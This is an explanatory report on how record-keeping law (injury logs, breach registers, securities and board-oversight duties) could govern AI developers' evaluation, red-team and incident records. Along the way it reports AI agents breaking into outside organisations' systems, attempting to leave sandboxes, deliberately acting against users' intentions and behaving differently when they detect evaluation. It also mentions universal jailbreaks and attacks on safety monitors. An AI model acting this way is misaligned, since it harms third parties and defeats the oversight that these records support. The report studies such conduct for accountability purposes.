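# Internal evaluation and incident logging requirements for AI developers

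## What an internal records duty is, and what AI developers have to record

An internal records duty is a legal duty to make, keep and protect records inside a firm, whether or not anyone outside asks for them. Such duties are old and common. For example, employers log workplace injuries, companies keep accounting records, and drug laboratories keep the original readings from their instruments. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have recently imposed related duties on developers of the most capable AI models. These developers' records include model test results, notes on attempts to break a model's safeguards, and lists of occasions when a model did something harmful or unexpected.

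### Recording, running the system, reporting

The terms "record-keeping" and "transparency" are often used for three different duties. An internal records duty requires a developer to make and keep records. A systems duty requires it to have the procedures, software and staff needed to make those records on time, completely and accurately. A reporting duty requires it to send information to an authority or publish it.

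The American rule on workplace injuries treats keeping internal records and reporting to the government as separate duties. *Recording and Reporting Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, in the federal government's online code (eCFR), requires employers to log each recordable injury within seven calendar days of learning of it. They must also set up a "reasonable procedure" for staff to report injuries, and a procedure is not reasonable if it would discourage a reasonable employee from reporting accurately. Separately, employers must notify OSHA, the workplace safety agency, of a death within 8 hours, and of an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. A company with ten or fewer employees generally doesn't have to keep a log but must still report a death, while a larger company logs many injuries that it doesn't have to report urgently.

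European data protection law combines all three. According to EDPB's *Personal data breaches* (2025), a guide from the EU's board of data protection authorities, an organisation must enter every breach of personal data in a register and should have internal processes that can detect breaches, for instance by analysing logs or network traffic. If a breach is likely to put people's rights at risk, the organisation must also notify its authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. In one of the guide's examples, an insurance agent finds that a badly set up spreadsheet lets him see data on two dozen customers who are not his. He tells the company and deletes the file. The company does not have to notify the authority, but it must still record the breach in its register.

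Those 72 hours start when the firm becomes aware of the breach. If its systems never register the breach, the clock never starts, the firm sends no notice, and it may not even have broken the reporting duty, since it knew of nothing to report. A reporting duty alone therefore favours firms that monitor least. The state laws' deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, which also run in hours or days, depend on detection in much the same way.

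Developers also need to read the records they store. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs in July 2026 found three cases in which the company's models had got into real organisations' computer systems, the earliest dating from April.

A system can also miss a whole stream of activity. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Any count of blocked requests for that traffic would have been zero, whether or not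 anyone had asked for something dangerous.

### How a test becomes a score

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run to inform a safety decision. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the steps for outside evaluators who use automatic grading. The paper is by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the EU.

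Suppose a developer wants to test how well a new model answers graduate-level science questions, using a set of 200. The evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test and exactly what it measures, then specifies the model version. Specifying the version takes care because two companies hosting the same model may serve it with materially different abilities. The evaluator also has to choose whether the model's safeguards are on or off.

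The next step is elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's best performance, for example by rewording the instructions or letting the model reason for longer. A poor prompt can make an able model look weak, but an evaluator who tunes the prompt on the same questions used for the final score will overstate the model's ability. The guide therefore suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, about 70 to 80% for tuning, and the rest for a final run, without looking at those last questions beforehand. Of the 200 questions, this leaves perhaps 45 for the final score.

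The evaluation code puts each of the 45 questions to the model, usually several times because the output varies between attempts. It saves a full transcript of each run, including inputs, outputs and any tool use. A few lines of code can then grade multiple-choice answers. A second language model with a marking scheme often grades open-ended answers, and the evaluator should check a sample of its grades against human judgement.

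Last, the evaluator turns the marks into a score, and the same transcripts can produce very different scores depending on the formula. Suppose a model attempts each question five times and has a one in five chance of being right each time. Its expected average over all attempts is 20%. If a question counts as solved when any of the five attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If at least three of the five must succeed, it is about 6%. The score is also uncertain when there are few questions. For example, a score of 60% on 45 questions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%.

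The evaluation pipeline is the whole sequence from model version and test items through runs, grading and analysis to the reported result. A later reader can reconstruct the score only if each step left a record. The guide therefore recommends keeping full logs of both the tested model and the grading model, along with the code version, the settings (including those the evaluator tried and dropped) and a label that distinguishes debugging runs from final ones. Evaluators may not all do this yet. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments issued by the US government's AI testing centre, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

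Many of the highest-stakes tests now involve AI agents, systems that pursue a goal on their own. The model picks a step, uses a tool such as a web browser or a program that runs code, reads the result, and then picks the next step. Evaluators normally confine agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a typical security test, the agent has to break into a mock network and retrieve hidden text.

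A score alone is especially weak evidence in agent evaluations. An agent may find the answer online or in a solution file left in the sandbox, and still be scored as having solved the task. Evaluators can tell the difference by checking the transcript. Since agents can work on a task for a long time, evaluators increasingly use AI tools to search the transcripts. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* encourages this practice.

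A developer's own staff, outside firms and government institutes run evaluations. The results heavily influence decisions about whether to release a model and what safeguards to put around it.

### Red-team records and incident logs

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. Red-teamers improvise rather than work through a fixed set of items, as evaluators do, and may finish with one successful attack or none. The record has to include how long they tried, what methods they used and what access they had, as well as any successful attacks, because a finding of "no weakness" means little without those details.

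Some red-teamers work for the developer and others come from outside. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of outside red-teaming. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers. Among other things, the testers found universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get round a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests, and the companies used the findings to strengthen those safeguards. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Findings like these help a developer decide which vulnerabilities to fix first and whether it can rely on a safeguard at all.

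An incident log is the firm's running list of harmful or unexpected events, with the action taken on each. It includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Entries may come from engineers, security staff or automated monitoring, and managers use them to decide whether to halt a test, what to repair and whom to warn. The log has to cover many more events than the "critical safety incidents" that the state laws require developers to report, because someone must note an event before anyone can judge whether it is reportable.

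A log entry seldom explains why an event happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers also retain activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used. An investigator could use these to tell, for example, whether an agent misunderstood its user or followed an instruction that an attacker had planted in something it read.

### Why the developer's own files matter

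Outsiders can test a model once it is public, but before then most of the evidence about it exists only inside the developer. Developers use their newest models internally before release to write code, generate training data and evaluate other models, and Charnock and colleagues argue that policymakers cannot currently see enough of this use to judge the risk. The period before release may also get longer. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer on this in interviews, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house and only a fifth expected public release. These are forecasts from a small group, but they suggest that many of the people closest to the work consider internal-only use likely.

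Public incident databases do not fill the gap. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) examined it in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, but it covered only tangible harms from systems in use, so it excluded near misses. Contributions to such databases are voluntary and, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out, usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Better collections draw on information from the companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. METR (2026) took its incidents partly from private disclosures by companies, which could include only cases the companies had noticed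 and kept a record of.

Firms may write records that flatter themselves, which is a reason to attach conditions to internal records rather than do without them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, favours a "trust but verify" approach that combines more disclosure with outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. Verification still requires records to check against. If a company publishes a score but has thrown away the transcripts, an auditor may be able to rerun the test, but cannot establish what evidence the company had when it decided to release the model.

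### Four questions to put to any records rule

Recordkeeping rules vary widely between industries, mostly in what a firm must record, how soon, how accurately, and who can check the records. The injury rule covers all four points concisely, and its requirements also show where recordkeeping is harder for AI.

Whether an employer must record a workplace incident depends mainly on its consequences, such as death, days away from work or medical treatment beyond first aid. A similar rule for AI developers would leave out the near misses from which they might learn most, such as an agent trying and failing to leave its sandbox.

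Under the eCFR, an employer has seven days from receiving the information to record it. For AI, software writes the transcript during the run, but the incident log entry can't be written until a person or a monitoring program recognises the event, which can be months later.

The rule requires a company executive to certify each year that they reasonably believe, based on their knowledge of how the firm recorded the information, that the summary of the log is correct and complete. The employer must keep updating the log for five years. The rule also states that recording an injury is not an admission of fault, which makes employers less reluctant to report honestly. But when the facts of a case change, the employer may delete the old entry, and an inspector may never learn what it was. Stricter regimes require an audit trail, which records who changed an entry, when and why, and keeps the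 earlier version recoverable. For AI developers, even an audit trail is not enough, because a record can describe a test accurately even though the test itself was misleading. This can happen when the elicitation was weak or when the model behaved differently because it detected signs that it was being evaluated.

Outsiders can check a record only if it still exists and they can get access to it. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), from an agency of the US Commerce Department, supports keeping documentation for as long as a system is in development or use and for some years afterwards. Commenters had proposed periods from three years to at least seven. Rights of access vary. An American employee can demand a copy of the injury log by the end of the next business day, and a European data protection authority can inspect the breach register. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’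 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, but the outside researchers who conducted it had no comparable right. OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the inquiry to a single week of a two-month episode, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

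## Company accounts and the duty to keep accurate books

American public companies have had a legal duty to keep internal records since Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1977. The Act is best known for banning bribes to foreign officials, but it also added section 13(b)(2) to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. That section requires companies with registered securities to keep accurate books and run a system of accounting controls, whether or not they do business abroad.

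Congress acted after the Watergate investigations uncovered large companies paying politicians out of secret funds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, encouraged other companies to come forward. According to a 1977 House committee report, more than 400 had by then admitted to questionable or illegal payments totaling well over $300 million. Gulf Oil, for example, had moved political money through a subsidiary in the Bahamas.

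Staff hid these bribes from auditors and directors by recording them as commissions or consulting fees, or by keeping the money in accounts that never appeared in the books. Congress therefore made the false records themselves unlawful, so the SEC could act on a false entry without first proving who had bribed whom.

### What the two clauses require

The first clause requires a company to keep books and records that "in reasonable detail, accurately and fairly reflect" its transactions and what it does with its assets (quoted in SEC's *Recordkeeping and Internal Controls Provisions*). The clause has no minimum amount. A company with billions in revenue violates it by recording a $5,000 bribe as a marketing expense, even though no investor would care about that amount.

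The second clause requires the company to have internal accounting controls that give "reasonable assurances" on four points: staff carry out transactions only as management has authorised, they record them well enough to prepare financial statements, only authorised people have access to the assets, and someone periodically compares the recorded assets with the real ones and follows up any difference. In a warehouse, for example, a manager might approve each purchase, a clerk might record it, the door might have a lock, and someone else might count the stock every quarter.

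World-Wide Coin Investments, a rare coin dealer in Atlanta, had few such controls. An employee could value a coin, buy it and write the cheque without anyone else reviewing the purchase. In 1983 a federal court held that the company had broken both clauses, and that the SEC did not have to prove intent.

The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 78m*, defines "reasonable detail" and "reasonable assurances" as the level of detail and assurance that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". Congress added this definition in 1988, after companies complained that the original text seemed to demand impossible precision. The members of Congress who negotiated the final wording explained that reasonableness includes weighing the cost of compliance. A company may therefore leave a small gap open when closing it would cost more than the company could ever lose through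 it.

The definition bases the required level of care on how managers look after their own interests. That works fairly well for accounts, since a company that loses track of its money usually suffers for it. It may work less well for tests of dangerous capabilities, where outsiders would bear most of the harm from a careless record.

### False entries and honest mistakes

A separate provision, section 13(b)(5), prohibits anyone from knowingly falsifying a company's books, getting round its accounting controls or failing to put them in place, as Global Relay's *SEC Rule 13(b)* summarises. Only these knowing violations can lead to criminal charges under the accounting provisions, and an individual who acts wilfully faces up to 20 years in prison.

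An honest error is not a crime. Suppose a clerk types $1,900 instead of $9,100 and a colleague corrects it at the end of the month. The company has probably not broken the law, because its books only have to be accurate in reasonable detail and its controls worked. If nobody compares the books with the bank statements and such errors pile up for years, the SEC can bring a civil case, even if everyone meant well. If a manager tells the clerk to enter a bribe as a consulting fee, both may have committed a crime.

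The statute is also more lenient when a company doesn't control another firm. If the company holds half or less of the firm's voting power, it only has to use its influence in good faith to get the firm to adopt proper accounting controls.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the cost of checking

The 1977 rules did not prevent the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. WorldCom, a telephone company, recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments, which made it look profitable. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires companies to check their controls and publish the result.

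The chief executive and chief financial officer must now personally certify each quarterly and annual report. Section 404(a) of the Act requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and section 404(b) requires many companies to hire an independent auditor to report on that assessment, as Rehmann's *Understanding internal control audits and their impact on smaller public companies* explains. Management must disclose any "material weakness", a flaw in those controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go uncaught.

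Most of the dispute about cost concerns the outside audit. *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* (Ho, 2025) reports that Representative Ann Wagner, at a House hearing in June 2025, put the cost for a small company at more than $1 million a year in some cases. Part of the reason is that auditors aren't allowed to audit their own work, so a small company can't ask its auditor to help build the controls and has to develop that expertise itself or buy it elsewhere.

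The Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found a similar pattern. In a sample of 96 companies, those subject to the audit had compliance costs 19% higher than exempt companies, but the exempt companies, which are generally smaller, had higher costs relative to their size. In testimony at the same hearing, Allen (2025) presented evidence that the audit requirement may also reduce both investment in innovation and its results at young firms, independently of their size. That could matter for AI developers, which are often young and spend heavily on research.

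The benefits are harder to measure. GAO looked at 100 cases from 2022 and 2023 in which companies had to correct published accounts. Of the 56 companies exempt from the audit, 41 (73%) reported material weaknesses in their controls, compared with 26 of the 44 that were not exempt (59%). This is weak evidence that the audit helps. The sample was not designed to represent companies in general, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the two groups were the same.

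The accounting researchers Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay produced a stronger estimate in a 2017 study of small companies exempt from the audit. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But about 9% of the companies wrongly reported that their controls worked, and the researchers estimated that leaving the faulty controls unfixed reduced operating results by $719 million. The second figure is much less certain than the first because it depends on an assumption about how much the companies would have gained by fixing their controls.

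Another objection is that the rules produce paperwork rather than accurate accounts. Cunningham (2025) told the hearing that the Act had become "a costly compliance architecture that too often prioritizes process over performance". A company can indeed document every approval step and still publish accounts that are wrong. But the objection is mostly about proving to an auditor that controls exist, and Cunningham asked for a reassessment of section 404(b), with accurate reporting as the goal. The objection has much less force against the basic duty to keep the books, without which nobody can tell a bribe from a fee. Removing the outside check also has a drawback if some companies wrongly declare their controls sound when no auditor checks.

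### Disclosure controls

Accounting controls cover money and assets. Rule 13a-15, which the SEC adopted under Sarbanes-Oxley, requires a second system, called disclosure controls and procedures. It covers all the information a company must put in its SEC filings, including business and legal risks. The company needs procedures to ensure that staff record and report this information on time and it reaches the managers who decide what to disclose. Management must evaluate these procedures every quarter.

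In January 2019, security staff at First American, a title insurance company, found a website flaw that exposed more than 800 million images of customer documents. They wrote a report, but the company had no procedure for getting it to the people who needed it. When a journalist asked about the flaw in May, executives issued public statements without knowing that their own staff had discovered it months earlier. The company paid the SEC about $490,000 in 2021.

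The SEC went further with Activision Blizzard. The video game company paid $35 million in 2023, partly because it had no system for collecting complaints of workplace misconduct and assessing whether investors should know about them. The SEC did not allege that any of the company's filings were false. Both companies settled, so no court tested how far the rule extends.

### The SolarWinds case

A court tested the SEC's approach in the case of SolarWinds, a Texas software company. Hackers working for the Russian state hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-monitoring program, Orion, and up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. The company disclosed the attack, known as SUNBURST, in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging fraud and inadequate accounting and disclosure controls.

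The accounting claim rested on the part of section 13(b)(2) that restricts access to assets. The SEC argued that source code and databases were among SolarWinds' most valuable assets, so weak passwords and loose access rights were failures of internal accounting controls. The agency had already used this theory in a similar claim against R.R. Donnelley, a printing and communications company, which paid $2.1 million to settle in June 2024, according to Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement*.

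In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the SEC's theory. He reasoned that the statute requires internal *accounting* controls, and that the provisions around the phrase about access to assets all concern transactions, financial statements and checking the books against what the company owns. Congress was worried about false accounts in 1977, not computer security. He added that if every measure that protects a valuable asset were an accounting control, the SEC could regulate the padlocks on a company's storage sheds and the background checks on its night guards.

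Morrison Foerster's *The SEC's Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds* points out that the ruling is the view of one trial judge, and that accounting controls may still cover cyber incidents that lead to unauthorised payments. Approving payments is an accounting matter, however the fraud is carried out. In 2018, for instance, the SEC examined nine companies that had sent almost $100 million to fraudsters who impersonated executives or suppliers by email.

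The disclosure claim is closer to what an AI developer would face with an incident log. SolarWinds' plan called for staff to score each security incident for severity and pass the more serious ones, including those affecting several customers, to executives who could decide whether to disclose them. In 2020 two customers, an office of the US Justice Department and the security company Palo Alto Networks, separately reported suspicious activity involving Orion. Staff scored both incidents too low to reach the executives, and both later turned out to be part of SUNBURST.

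Engelmayer accepted, for the purpose of the ruling, that staff had misclassified the incidents. He still dismissed the claim because the SEC had not identified a flaw in how SolarWinds designed the plan, and two errors were not enough to show that the system was deficient, since even a sound system can produce mistakes. He similarly judged the company's risk warnings by what it knew at the time rather than with hindsight.

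This seems logically right, but it makes it hard to prove that a system is bad. Two misclassified incidents out of two thousand suggest an ordinary error rate, while two out of five suggest a broken process. To tell the difference, an investigator needs a record of all the incidents, including the ones staff dismissed as minor, and usually only the company has that record.

The judge allowed one part of the case to go ahead, a fraud claim over a statement on SolarWinds' website. The statement said that the company used strong passwords and limited employees' access to its systems, but internal messages and presentations described serious problems with both. One password was "solarwinds123". The judge allowed the claim even though SolarWinds had written the statement for customers rather than investors.

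The SEC permanently dropped the case before trial in November 2025, "in the exercise of its discretion", and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case (SEC, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). As a result, no appeal court has reviewed Engelmayer's reading of the accounting clause in this case, and nobody has established whether the website statement was fraudulent.

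American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders also feared the SEC would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments, leading security chiefs to stop writing down the weaknesses they found. The fear was reasonable, since the surviving claim relied on such documents, but SolarWinds could have avoided that claim by correcting its website, without changing its internal records. Section 13(b)(2) does not protect candid security assessments the way the workplace injury rule's clause on admissions of fault protects injury records.

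### Anthropic as a listed company

These rules began to apply to Anthropic when it listed its shares in November 2026. They already covered Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, which have been public for years, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed earlier in 2026. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but its chief executive has signalled that it will not go ahead for now, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Because coverage depends on how a company raises money, a private company without registered securities has none of these duties, although OpenAI's models may be as dangerous as Anthropic's.

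Anthropic won't have to meet all of these duties at once. SEC rules let a newly listed company wait until its second annual report to include management's assessment of controls and the auditor's report on them. For Anthropic, that would be early 2028. The duties to keep accurate books and maintain disclosure controls have no grace period.

The accounting clauses cover little of a developer's safety work. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion in 2025 on computing to train and run its models. Section 13(b)(2) now requires it to record such payments accurately and make sure that someone authorised them, but not to record what the computers did. If Anthropic pays an outside firm $50,000 to attack a model's safeguards, it must record the payment but doesn't have to record whether the attack succeeded.

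Disclosure controls may reach further, because Anthropic has told investors that safety affects its business. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's public filing of October 2026 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. Some of these concern evaluations. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, quote an earlier version of the prospectus, in which Anthropic said that models' possible awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Anthropic also acknowledged that AI-assisted research could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

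Anthropic also said that new models drive customer use and therefore revenue. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the company's warning that capabilities discovered after release could force it to withdraw or retrain models "at significant expense". If a safety test found a serious problem and delayed a flagship model by three months, the delay could matter to investors and affect what Anthropic has to say in its next quarterly report. Its disclosure controls would need to bring the finding to the managers who prepare that report. Whether the finding must also reach the directors depends mainly on their separate duty of oversight.

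A test result with no significant effect on the business would not trigger any of this. US securities law requires a company to disclose only the items on the SEC's forms and whatever else is needed to keep its statements from being misleading, even if investors would like to know more.

Anthropic's filing contains 93 pages of warnings, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that it still plays down the danger and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. The warnings do give Anthropic some legal protection. Judge Engelmayer dismissed the claims over SolarWinds' risk warnings partly because the company had described the risk of a cyberattack in sobering terms. Anthropic's language is far stronger.

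A general warning about a risk protects a company less once the event has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California allowed shareholders to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over filings that described data security risks as possibilities when staff had already found a flaw exposing users' private data. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* paraphrases Anthropic as warning that its safeguards may be "inadvertently disabled". Anthropic's lawyers need a reliable list of the times when safeguards were off to know whether "may" is still accurate. That list would include the period of almost a year when contractor traffic went unscreened.

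The same problem can arise with statements outside the filings. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress its models' intrusions into outside systems were best understood as the result of "misconfiguration", and later backed away from that explanation. A listed company that misleads investors with an explanation like this can face a fraud claim, as SolarWinds did over its website. The transcripts of the runs would be among the best evidence of whether the explanation was accurate.

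Yet neither section 13(b)(2) nor Rule 13a-15 specifically requires a developer to keep those transcripts. Another part of Sarbanes-Oxley, which also applies to private companies, makes it a crime to destroy or falsify any record to obstruct a federal investigation. It does not require anyone to create the record, and it does not stop a company from routinely deleting old transcripts for ordinary reasons such as storage costs. If an agent tries to leave its sandbox, fails and costs the company nothing, Anthropic can generally leave the attempt out of its records without breaking the accounting or disclosure rules.

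## Company boards and the duty to have safety information reach directors

Directors are supposed to supervise their company, but most work elsewhere and meet a few times a year, so they know mainly what managers tell them. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, therefore has law requiring directors to make an honest effort to set up a system that gets important information to them, and to act on that information. This duty of oversight comes from court decisions and applies to private companies as well as listed ones.

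Shareholders enforce the duty through a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues. Shareholders can take over the claim only if they allege specific facts suggesting that the directors can't judge it fairly, usually because most of them would probably be liable. Most of the decisions below come from this early stage, when the court asks whether the allegations would be enough if true.

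### Caremark and Stone v. Ritter

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors did not have to run a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen read that decision narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* and set out the modern duty.

Caremark was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. It paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of them referred patients to it. Federal law prohibits paying for referrals of patients on government health insurance. According to one indictment, a Minneapolis doctor received more than $1.1 million. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in total, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the misconduct.

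Allen wrote that directors must make sure the company has "information and reporting systems" reasonably designed to give managers and the board "timely, accurate information" about legal compliance and business performance. One reason was that a board can't supervise without information. Another was that federal sentencing guidelines had begun to reward companies for detecting and reporting their own violations, so any sensible board would want a system for doing so. He left the level of detail to the directors' business judgment.

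Allen also made the duty hard to enforce. Directors who didn't know about the wrongdoing are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as never trying to set up a reporting system. Caremark had an internal audit plan, an ethics manual and a confidential hotline, and its outside auditor had found no material weaknesses in its controls. Allen called the claims "extremely weak" and approved a settlement made up mostly of promises to supervise more closely.

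The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006). Directors breach the duty if they completely fail to put any reporting system or controls in place, or if they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring warning signs ("red flags"). In either case, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job, which the law treats as bad faith. This matters in practice because Delaware lets a company's charter protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

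*Stone* shows how much a reporting system protects directors from liability. AmSouth, a bank, paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff had failed to report suspicious transactions, including some by two men running a Ponzi scheme. A federal regulator concluded that AmSouth's anti-money-laundering program "lacked adequate board and management oversight". The shareholders still lost their suit against the directors, because AmSouth had a compliance officer who briefed the board every year, a compliance department of nineteen people and a board committee that reviewed the program every quarter. The shareholders also conceded that the directors had seen no red flags.

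### Blue Bell and Boeing

In 2015 three people died after eating listeria-contaminated products from Blue Bell Creameries, a privately held ice cream maker in Texas. The company recalled everything it had made, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but a shareholder who inspected the board's minutes found no mention of them, according to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Marchand v. Barnhill*.

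The directors answered that Blue Bell had sanitation manuals and outside audits, and that managers kept the board informed about operations. A lower court agreed and dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2019. The board had no food safety committee, no regular process for receiving food safety reports and no recorded discussion of the positive tests, according to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*. The court accepted that Blue Bell had "nominally complied with FDA regulations", according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles. But following the food regulator's rules at the plant did not mean that anyone told the directors about contamination. The court called food safety "mission critical" because a company that makes only ice cream can't survive if its ice cream is unsafe.

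Boeing had far more managers and committees than Blue Bell, but its board still lacked a reporting line for safety. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. In both cases, flight software that relied on a single sensor pushed the nose down. The following account comes from the shareholders' complaint, as Vice Chancellor Zurn summarized it in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021).

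Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none had aircraft safety in its charter. The audit committee dealt with risk in general, but it never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between the start of its development and its grounding. Mid-level managers handled complaints to Boeing's internal Safety Review Board and had no channel to the directors. In the summer of 2018, a senior engineer at the 737 factory wrote to the program's general manager that "all my internal warning bells are going off". He retired soon afterwards, and his warning never reached the directors. After the first crash, the chief executive took a week to contact them.

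Zurn concluded that the shareholders had adequately alleged a complete lack of a safety reporting system and a failure to respond to a red flag. JD Supra reports that the case later settled for $237.5 million. An AI developer could easily end up with a similar structure if a competent safety team sends its findings to the head of engineering and nobody is responsible for passing them to the board.

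### Clovis Oncology and the looser measure

Clovis Oncology's directors did receive the important information. The company had no drugs on the market, and its prospects depended largely on Roci, a lung cancer drug it was developing in a race with AstraZeneca. *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Vice Chancellor Slights, 2019) allowed shareholders to sue over how Clovis reported the drug's results.

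The main result of the trial was the response rate, the percentage of patients whose tumors shrank meaningfully. Clovis had chosen a standard protocol called RECIST, which the shareholders said counts a response only when a later scan confirms it. Suppose one scan shows a response in 60 of 100 patients, but a later scan confirms it in only 30. The response rate is 30% under that rule and 60% if unconfirmed responses count. The complaint alleged that Clovis combined confirmed and unconfirmed responses in its public figures while saying the figures followed RECIST.

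| Period | What the directors saw | What Clovis told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2014 | 58%, with some patients still awaiting second and third scans | 58% |
| Late 2014 | A forecast of under 60%, and possibly under 50%, by mid-March | 67% |
| April 2015 | 37% to 53%, depending on the group of patients | 59% |
| Autumn 2015 | 46%, labeled as mixing confirmed and unconfirmed responses | 60% |

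In July 2015 managers received final data showing a rate of 42%. A week later Clovis sold shares worth more than $316 million, using a prospectus that gave the rate as 60% and that every director had signed. The true figure came out only after the US drug regulator, the FDA, asked for more data. In November Clovis announced that the confirmed rate was as low as 28 to 34%, and its share price fell 70%.

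Slights rejected the claim that Clovis had no reporting system, since a board committee was responsible for compliance with FDA rules and the directors reviewed the trial at every meeting. But he let the claim that they had ignored red flags proceed. Several directors were experts in drug development, and their own slides labeled some of the numbers as unconfirmed, so he inferred that they understood the difference between confirmed and unconfirmed responses. Clovis disputed the shareholders' reading of the protocol and argued that the FDA accepted unconfirmed responses for interim results, but Slights didn't decide that question. He also warned that the shareholders might struggle to prove that poor oversight caused the loss, because the drug may simply not have worked.

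Clovis is the closest of these cases to a misreported AI evaluation, since the dispute was about which formula the company should have used on its own test data. The model described earlier had an expected score of 20% as an average over five attempts, but 67% if a single success was enough. Suppose the questions test knowledge useful for making biological weapons, and the developer has promised extra safeguards if the any-of-five score exceeds 50%. If staff report 20% to the board, with a small note saying "average of five attempts", the figure is correct, but directors would wrongly conclude that the extra safeguards aren't required. A commercial race would make the lower figure tempting, just as competition made the higher one tempting at Clovis.

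The analogy has limits. The FDA had to approve Roci before Clovis could sell it, and the agency's questions brought out the confirmed rate. A developer may face no such questions before it releases a model. AI also has few measures as settled as RECIST, so a developer could more plausibly defend either formula. And it would be harder to infer that directors understood the note if they had never worked with AI evaluations, which unfortunately gives shareholders the least protection when their board lacks that experience.

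### Officers and board papers

Directors depend on senior managers to pass information up. In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery held for the first time that corporate officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, according to King & Spalding's *Delaware Chancery Court Holds Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight*. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's, accusing him of ignoring sexual harassment across the company and taking part in it. The court's opinion, *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), connects the officers' duty to the board's need for information, which must come from the people who run the company day to day.

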